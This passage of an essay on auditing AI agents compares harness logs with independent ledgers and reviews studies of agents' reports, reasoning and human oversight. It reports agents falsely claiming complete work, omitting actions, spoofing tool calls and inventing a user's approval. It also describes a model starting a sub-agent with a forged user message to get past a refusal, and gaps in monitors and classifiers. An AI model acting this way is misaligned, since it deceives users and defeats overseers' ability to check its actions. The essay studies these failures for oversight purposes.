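A program then compares the harness's record with the ledger. It splits the record into units, each a piece of agent text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output. Units found only in the ledger are omissions, and units found only in the record are ones the harness added or rewrote. In the payslip case, the ledger would contain the model's call to `forward_message` with the broker's address, while the record would describe a draft. The program would report the missing forward and the unsupported draft.

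The comparison also needs a short list of exemptions because harnesses legitimately write some text of their own, such as error notices. The choice of exemptions affects how many honest records the program flags, so Dai and colleagues tested it under several conditions.

| Records tested | False or missing content reported | Honest records wrongly flagged as containing added or changed text |
|---|---|---|
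| aider, made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out runs with DeepSeek's model, five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three formats, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two more formats, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the second row understates the program's false alarm rate, because Dai and colleagues added some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 honest records, mostly because of a final tool output that the harness never sent back to the model. The third row is better evidence, since they set every rule and exemption before the first run. The program could still detect mismatches, since it flagged all 199 honest records that Dai and colleagues compared with the ledgers of different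 runs.

The zero in the third row covers only added or changed text. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, correctly each time, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. This is perhaps the most persuasive result in the study, because the check revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for.

The last row needs a small correction. The scoring script Dai and colleagues had prepared couldn't properly read one of the two formats, so it found only 47 of the 56 alterations. Reading that format correctly gives 52.

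The program did far better than the readers, but it had the ledger and they didn't. Dai and colleagues never asked readers to look for alterations using the ledger. They did give it to readers who were trying to name the fault, and it made almost no difference on the primary runs. Claude's score on the GPT-5.5 runs was six points lower with the ledger, though the uncertainty is large enough that this may be chance. It seems sensible to have a program compare the accounts and a person look only at the differences.

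The mechanism added modest overhead. Apart from the rules for each format, it took about 230 lines of code, and the proxy added roughly a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold about as much data as the records it checks, but the study's version used 2.78 times as much space because it kept repeated copies of files that some harnesses rewrite at every step. For a mail assistant, the privacy risk that comes with any full log might be a larger drawback.

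### What the ledger can't establish

Agreement between the audit log and the response stream shows that the harness reported its traffic correctly, but what the model wrote may still be false. If the model falsely tells the tenant that it only saved a draft, both records will contain that sentence.

A ledger of model traffic also can't reveal that the harness gave the model false information. Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that it reported failed tests as passes, both to the model and in the record. The false result entered the ledger at the model boundary, but the exit codes at the environment boundary exposed it in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failed test. The same check flagged none of 14 comparison runs.

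However, exit codes reveal little about printed output. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has no copy of it. One of the two alterations that the program missed in the 66 was in such an output, where someone had changed a failed test to a pass. The ledger also has no independent copy of the user's instructions, so comparing the accounts won't settle a disagreement between the tenant and the harness about what the tenant asked for.

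The study's environment was also much simpler than a mailbox. The agents worked on small programming tasks inside a sandbox, where the ledger could record every process and file. In the payslip example, the event that matters happens at the mail provider. Process records from the tenant's computer might show that a mail program had contacted the provider, but only the provider's log would show what the program sent. An outside ledger for office work would therefore need records from the services the agent uses, and some services may not provide them.

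Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it, so if an agent company controls both the harness and the ledger, a customer still has to trust the company. The model provider's stored copy can serve as an independent check if the provider is a separate business. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. These also matched, but an investigator can't assume that the provider's copy will be complete.

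### Keeping the log away from the agent

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that AI agents can sometimes alter their own logs. Developers should therefore keep logs out of reach of the agents' tools, just as an operating system's kernel writes the audit trail for the programs that run on it.

Many agents don't yet have this separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most keep a simple log file with less protection than operating systems give theirs. It recommends letting only the runtime write to the log and making the storage append-only or tamper-evident. This would protect the log from the agent, but not from mistakes by the runtime. SWE-agent would have omitted the same tool calls no matter how well its log file was protected.

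Signing keys need the same separation. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that stamps one of its files using a key stored on the same machine. According to the paper, the stamp reveals accidental damage but can't prove the file is authentic if a hostile program is running under the same user account. For stronger proof, the paper suggests a key held by the organisation.

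In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues gave the harness and the ledger separate database accounts, so the harness could not write entries in the ledger's name. They also made the logging proxy the harness's only route to the network, and no outside connection succeeded by any other route in the 84 runs.

For the record to be complete, it is also important that the agent can't bypass the point where its actions are recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a gateway that no action can bypass as an example of what an auditor needs beyond signatures. A record from a gateway in front of the mail tool is therefore better evidence than a log inside the harness, provided that all mail has to pass through the gateway.

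### When the logs are missing

Sometimes there is no log to compare. The company may have deleted it, or someone may have copied an agent's text into a report without the record of its origin. *Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) discusses implicit execution tracing, which tries to recover part of the missing record from the text itself. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail.

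It works when several agents write parts of the same text. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly shifts the model's choice of tokens, the words and word fragments it writes. A reader doesn't notice the difference, but an auditor who holds the keys can measure it. For each token $j$ and agent $a$, the auditor computes a score $x_j(a)$ for how well the token fits that agent's key. Single tokens say little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of $w$ tokens:

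$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The agent with the highest average is the most likely author of that stretch. The auditor then marks a boundary between passages wherever the agent with the highest average changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. A general-purpose chatbot that had only the text got less than a third right, and earlier watermarking methods, which also hide a signal in the text, got roughly 74% to 84%. The overlap between the recovered passages and the true ones was 0.814 to 0.843, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The method was better at recovering the order of the agents' passages, scoring 0.912 to 0.949 on a similar scale. The order of passages in the finished text doesn't show which agents communicated with each other while producing it.

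The results were weaker for identifying whose mistake caused a failure, which an investigator is more likely to ask about. Nian, Cao and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs, then tried three ways of finding the agent responsible. With the recovered identities, they were right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without them, but they still blamed the wrong agent more than three times in four. Even with the original names in place, the same three approaches found the right agent in only 33% to 54% of cases, so much of the difficulty does not come from missing logs.

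The method also works only if the agents used their keys when they wrote the text and the auditor has a registry of those keys. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not address people who deliberately suppress or forge it. An organisation careful enough to set this up would probably keep ordinary logs too, so the method seems most useful for text that has left the organisation's systems.

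*Auditable Agents* states that this kind of recovery doesn't replace good logging. It can't repair a record that someone has altered or determine whether an agent followed a rule. It wouldn't help the tenant, because the assistant forwarded an existing message and wrote no text for an auditor to examine. If the harness's log were gone, the tenant would have to ask the mail provider.

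## Whether what the agent tells the user matches what it did

Most tenants would look at what the assistant had told them before checking with the mail provider. That includes the notices that scrolled past, perhaps some of its reasoning, and the closing report. Dai and colleagues found that the harness doesn't always pass all of this on correctly. Even when it does, some parts deserve much more trust than others.

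### Which parts of the stream to trust

An action notice ranks first if the harness builds it from a tool call it has carried out, because the agent can't easily make such a notice false. The agent can't forward the payslip without calling `forward_message`, and it can't influence the harness's fixed wording. The notice may still be vague, and it shows what the agent requested rather than what happened next.

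*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. A display that took its notices from the text of such a transcript could show the user actions that never happened.

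A real call can also contain a false statement in its arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, describes a deletion that required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 satisfied the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. A log could record that call accurately and still contain the made-up approval, so the harness should take approvals directly from the user, never from the model.

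Tool outputs rank second. They come from the tool or an outside service, and they show results as well as requests. But a coding agent decides which checks to run and how much of the output to keep. In one session from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line and announced "All clean." That line confirmed only that the check had run, because the checker can print it even when there are errors. A later check found an error. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the healthy result was for the previous version.

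Screenshots have the same weakness. A screenshot is good evidence of what was on the screen, but the agent may have chosen what to put there. The *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an agent that submitted a screenshot of a mock application as proof of its work.

The tenant's case is simpler because the mail provider writes the confirmation and the assistant can't edit it. Output from an outside service, like this confirmation, is arguably better evidence than the notice because it shows that the message went out.

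Reasoning text ranks third. Nothing checks it, but the model writes it before acting and often uses it to decide what to do. The closing report ranks last because the model writes it for a reader after the work is done, when a false sentence can't disrupt the work and may make it look better.

| Part of the stream | Who writes it | Would it reveal the forwarded payslip? |
|---|---|---|
| Action notice | The harness, from the tool call | Yes, as a forward to the broker's address, if the notice includes the recipient. It would name the attachment only if the harness looked it up |
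| Tool output | The mail provider | Yes, as a confirmation that a message went out, though perhaps without the attachment's name |
| Reasoning text | The model, before the call | Possibly. It could mention the broker's request, or nothing at all |
| Closing report | The model, at the end | No. It mentions the summary and the draft to the landlord |

This order is almost the reverse of ranking the parts by how easy they are to read. The closing report is short, polite and addressed to the tenant, while the notice that would reveal the forward is one technical line among a dozen.

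### How often closing reports are wrong

Smyth and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled test. They asked twelve models to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. The tasks were feasible, and all the files fitted into each model's working memory. The researchers compared each final report with the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the agent, so an agent that skimmed every file would have passed.

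Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent's report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. More than half of all runs therefore gave the user a false impression of what the agent had read. The models misled users in different ways.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review |
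|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew about the gap.

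Delegation did not make agents report more honestly. In a separate experiment with six models, agents that had to use sub-agents more often opened every file. But when their reviews were incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

These rates come from five demanding scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues designed partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. The results are good evidence that agents misreport long, tedious work, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents in general do so.

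*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* is a better guide to ordinary use. It compares one report from each of 435 randomly chosen sessions between developers and coding agents with the earlier conversation and tool records. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 of those contained three or more.

The study also classified 339 false or unsupported claims from cases in which a user objected and the agent conceded. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work achieved, for instance by promising that a plugin would start normally after a test that used a stand-in for the real service. Only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. That low share is weak reassurance for the tenant, because every case began with a user noticing something, and users don't object to a report about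 an email they don't know exists.

Asking the agent to check again may not help. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked the agent to confirm item by item that a feature worked. The agent reported that all ten tasks were in place, citing "executable verification". The developer's next message contained an error from the feature, caused by a missing database column.

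Some agents report tests that never took place. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents. The record contradicted claims in six of the builders' final reports, and in four of those six the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In a separate part of the test, the finished agents reported on their own work, and in 13 of 33 runs at least one report conflicted with the logs or the files. However, the record contradicted none of the 21 builders' reports that admitted failure or partial completion. A reader can therefore trust an agent's report of failure more than a report of success.

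Anthropic describes a case in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 invented a test result. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game during a chat where it could not run code, then reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation for that point in the reply indicated that the model had never run the experiment. Such translations are imperfect, but this one suggests that the model had the information it needed to report honestly.

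Anthropic's rates are far lower than those in the other studies. An automated classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes because the final report contradicted what the model had done, and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in the same training environments. The gap between 0.18% and 37% has more to do with how false reports were defined and which tasks were used than with the models. The classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, whereas the study of developers' sessions also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, and Smyth and colleagues chose tasks that tempt an agent to stop early.

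### Actions the report leaves out

The tenant's problem is more an omission than a false claim. The assistant did summarise the mail and draft the reply, so its closing report could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the payslip. A study that checks claims one by one would miss the omission.

Fewer tests check for omissions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares a coding agent's last message with its command log. It counts runs in which the agent claims that tests pass without having run any, executes a destructive command without mentioning it, or edits files and then says almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most of the other configurations never did. With so few runs, the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. The combined count also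 doesn't distinguish an unreported destructive command from a very short final message.

Anthropic also tested whether models tell the user when they use a leaked answer. It gave them programming tasks whose solution was already in the working files, for example in a change that someone had made and later reversed. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user. Using it broke no rule about access, but a user who wanted to know whether the model could solve the problem itself would be misled.

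A model that makes fewer false claims may still leave out just as much. In Anthropic's broader audit, where one model probes another in thousands of simulated situations, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim it had finished tasks when it hadn't. But it scored broadly similarly to them on leaving out important facts and on failing to disclose its own bad or lazy behaviour.

Software can fill this gap even if the model doesn't improve. The harness already records which messages the agent sent and which files it deleted, so it could list them under the closing report. The tenant would then read "1 message forwarded, 1 draft saved" below a paragraph that mentions only the draft.

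### What reasoning text gives away

Models often state unwanted intentions openly in their reasoning. In one case from Anthropic's internal use, a sub-agent refused to post a code review because the order came from another agent, not the user. Fable 5.1 reasoned that the sub-agent had refused "because a peer's message isn't consent", and that a new session might treat the same instruction as the user's own. It then started a new sub-agent with a message written as if the user had sent it, with an instruction not to seek confirmation again. The user had written only "post". An automatic check blocked the command. Anyone reading the reasoning would also have understood the plan, which the message was designed to conceal.

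METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. A model working out a complicated plan must therefore put much of it in the text, and METR concluded that monitoring this text was likely to work. Anthropic similarly reported that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 was a good reflection of what the model went on to do.

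The argument applies to hard tasks, and forwarding an email is easy. The model could do it with a single call and write nothing about it. Even a harmful task can require little writing. In Anthropic's tests, researchers instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a covert side task, such as weakening a firewall, during ordinary work on a computer. It succeeded in about half its attempts with extended reasoning switched off and only one short sentence allowed per turn. The model was following instructions, so the test is weak evidence of how often it would do this unprompted, but reasoning text can't be relied on to reveal every simple action.

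Models are also getting better at controlling their reasoning. Mythos 5.1 followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain more reliably than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning may become harder to monitor.

### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of what it did. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

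Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning, "I'll skip the slow test and report a pass", then does so. If a grader lowers its score for that sentence, the agent can earn a better score by running the test or by leaving the sentence out. Training rewards both changes equally, but leaving the sentence out takes less work. An overseer who read only the reasoning would see far fewer admissions and might conclude that the training had worked.

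Because this was an accident and not a controlled experiment, other features of the run may have contributed. Still, the change went in the expected direction, and Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Once developers train on the text that overseers read, fewer worrying sentences are no longer good evidence of fewer worrying actions. Developers then need to measure the actions separately, for example by checking the tool calls.

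The companies that METR assessed said they did not intentionally train reasoning to look legible. Google's penalty was also unintentional, so such statements offer only limited assurance. A developer would also have to check which text each part of its training scores.

### Users often see only a summary

Most of this evidence concerns the full reasoning, which developers can read but users often can't, because some products show only a summary. A summary of Fable 5.1's plan might have read "Starting a new session to post the review", which would have been accurate but would have left out the remark about consent that revealed the plan.

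Anthropic's audit scores models for reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only what the model showed the user. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure the share of conversations in which a user would have been surprised.

Google's result is also an argument for keeping the full reasoning text from users. If customers saw every blunt or confused sentence, developers would feel pressure to make the reasoning more presentable, and training it to look better could make it less informative. A reasonable compromise might be to leave the reasoning untrained, let monitors and investigators read it, and give users notices of the agent's actions that don't depend on the reasoning.

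### Training agents to report honestly

Closing reports raise a different problem because developers have to train agents to write them, and the results depend on what the grader can see. If the grader sees only the report, it can't distinguish an agent that opened 200 files from one that merely claims it did, and making the claim takes much less work than opening the files. If the grader also has the transcript, it can reward the report for being accurate.

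Smyth and colleagues suspect that graders of the first kind explain much of the overclaiming, though they didn't test this. The training tasks may also have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, and never had to learn the difference between doing something and claiming to have done it. The first explanation has some support from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and reported reducing the problem by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

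Results on other measures have improved too. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post interpreting Anthropic's June system card, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. These comparisons are between models that differ in many ways, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training for honesty.

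The gains also depend heavily on the task. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after its work on o3, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues examined. Fable 5, with its 4.6% rate for code summaries, falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 53 incomplete runs. Rewarding a model for admitting that a task is impossible doesn't necessarily teach it to admit that it left a feasible task unfinished.

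## Whether a reader notices an unwanted action

Even if the harness records the forwarded payslip accurately and shows the tenant a notice that includes the broker's address, the tenant still has to read the notice and realise that they never asked for the payslip to go there. Recent experiments suggest that many people would miss this, though how many do depends heavily on what the screen shows and whether they have reason to be suspicious.

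### Approving one action at a time

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the payslip case. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks permission to send. The tool and recipient are allowed, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer has a reason to refuse only if they connect the attachment to the earlier copying step and to the user's restriction.

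Eighty unpaid volunteers judged twelve requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
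| The same facts, reorganised around what the steps add up to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last display added no new facts but joined the existing ones into a statement, for instance that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. This may have helped, but after adjustment the plausible effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the last two displays.

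These volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than the tenant would, because half the requests were bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which dangerous requests were rare. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

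The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who click quickly reach a fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making an automatic alternative the default. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times the measured rate for approval prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

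### Checking finished work

Many users skip the individual steps and look at the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

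They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. The study also traced where each check failed.

| How far the programmer got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
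| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Most programmers who missed a defect had done some extra checking, but not the check that would have exposed it. The tenant could make the same mistake by carefully proofreading the draft to the landlord without checking whether the assistant had sent anything.

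Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants improved from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of that.

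A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, a tenant who catches the assistant in a mistake might trust it again after it gets one task right.

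A bug in a function is probably harder to spot than a notice about an email. But unlike the tenant, the programmers had a written list of requirements and knew which piece of work to check.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display would help. They ran three studies, with twelve people in each, on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a web browser and lists its steps. In the first study, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

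The second study compared three ways of summarising a run. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough, but the participants' explanations are consistent with the result. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, but a reasonable sequence of steps can include one that was badly executed.

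For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully, as participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one. They caught wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds rather than 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the ordinary one.

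The ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers placed them based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A display that mixes the agent's account with records like this can make users more confident without making them more accurate.

### When the agent works against its user

People in these studies knew they were supposed to evaluate the agent, but *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants ordinary jobs, such as choosing the best candidate for a post, and an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, a malicious email hijacks a mail agent, which then steals information and deletes the evidence. Overall, 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% had felt confident they could perceive the risks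 of AI.

An agent that deletes the evidence leaves its user little to notice, so not all of these misses reflect inattention. But technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent because participants took them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made the problem easy to check, and a line in the stream such as "This message contains an external link" would do neither.

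Oversight does help in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, to test whether oversight protects people from manipulative web pages. Hossain and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that overseers avoid more manipulation, but their attention narrows and they expend more mental effort.

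Supervision may matter most before anything goes wrong. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but participants using those strategies were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible. Developers seem to have independently reached a similar conclusion. Those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) configured agents in advance to avoid particular mistakes and revised plans with them before work began. The tenant could likewise tell the assistant not to send anything, which would be easier than spotting the forward among a dozen notices.

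### What users do outside the laboratory

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. Attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But paid testers in the experiment approved most of the dangerous commands too, which makes carelessness a more plausible explanation. Users reject plans more often, 39% of the time. A plan gives them something substantial to judge, though they may also reject one because they prefer another approach.

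As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' oversight of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages, and they stop the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

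Users' reasons for interrupting Claude suggest that they mostly notice problems that hold up their work. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. An unwanted action that takes a second and delays nothing, such as forwarding a payslip, may be easier to miss. The interruption rate counts only what users noticed, so it doesn't measure how much they missed.

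Close attention also has a drawback. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely makes the user "more of a maintainer of AI".

Anthropic also looked beyond its coding product, at nearly a million tool calls made through its public API. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. That share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, so people were involved less often where there was more to check. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

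These estimates may understate human review because Anthropic saw each call in isolation and could not tell whether a customer reviewed the work later. They may also overstate it, since a person can be "in the loop" of a task without having read a particular call.

### What monitors catch

A monitor can read every call and doesn't get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) takes over most approvals. Anthropic ran it on the same dangerous commands the paid testers had seen. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), and its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

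The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so sending every command to both would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

But the commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, and the testers lacked a real user's knowledge of what was wanted. The result supports replacing habitual clicking with a classifier, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a classifier should replace a user's judgement on a close call. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but notes that it still let 11% of the harmful actions through.

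Anthropic's classifier does worse on real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them, as noted earlier. That rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier can identify this as risky and still treat the user's remark as consent.

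Those are separate judgements, and the payslip case depends almost entirely on the second, because forwarding an email is not dangerous in itself. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, so that neither can lead it to approve an action. If the mail assistant had the same design, its classifier would not see the broker's email or the attached payslip.

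Cases where permission is unclear seem to be the hardest. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code's auto mode on 253 actions from tasks where the user's aim was clear but the target, scale or risk was not. Auto mode's miss rate was significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because some file edits never reach the classifier that checks actions. Claude Code lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because developers can normally review and reverse them.

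Monitors can also connect several steps. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks which earlier files and data went into each new file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When a record is too incomplete for it to decide, it reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. This is probably the right design for a file like `report.csv`, whose name doesn't show where its contents came from.

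Some evidence suggests that automated readers find problems that users don't notice. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with such points were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. Users had complained about some of the problems, only hinted at others, and apparently could not perceive some. More capable models were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms.

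This is encouraging, but it concerns conversations rather than agent runs, and the search starts from the user's reaction. The tenant doesn't know about the forward, so they would have no reason to sound annoyed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a benchmark that is closer to the tenant's problem. It tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent never raised with its user, and whether they can locate the evidence so that the user can check it.

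### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad runs are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a serious unwanted action, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad runs (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

In general, if $p$ is the share of runs that are bad, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

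$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add ten true alerts, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

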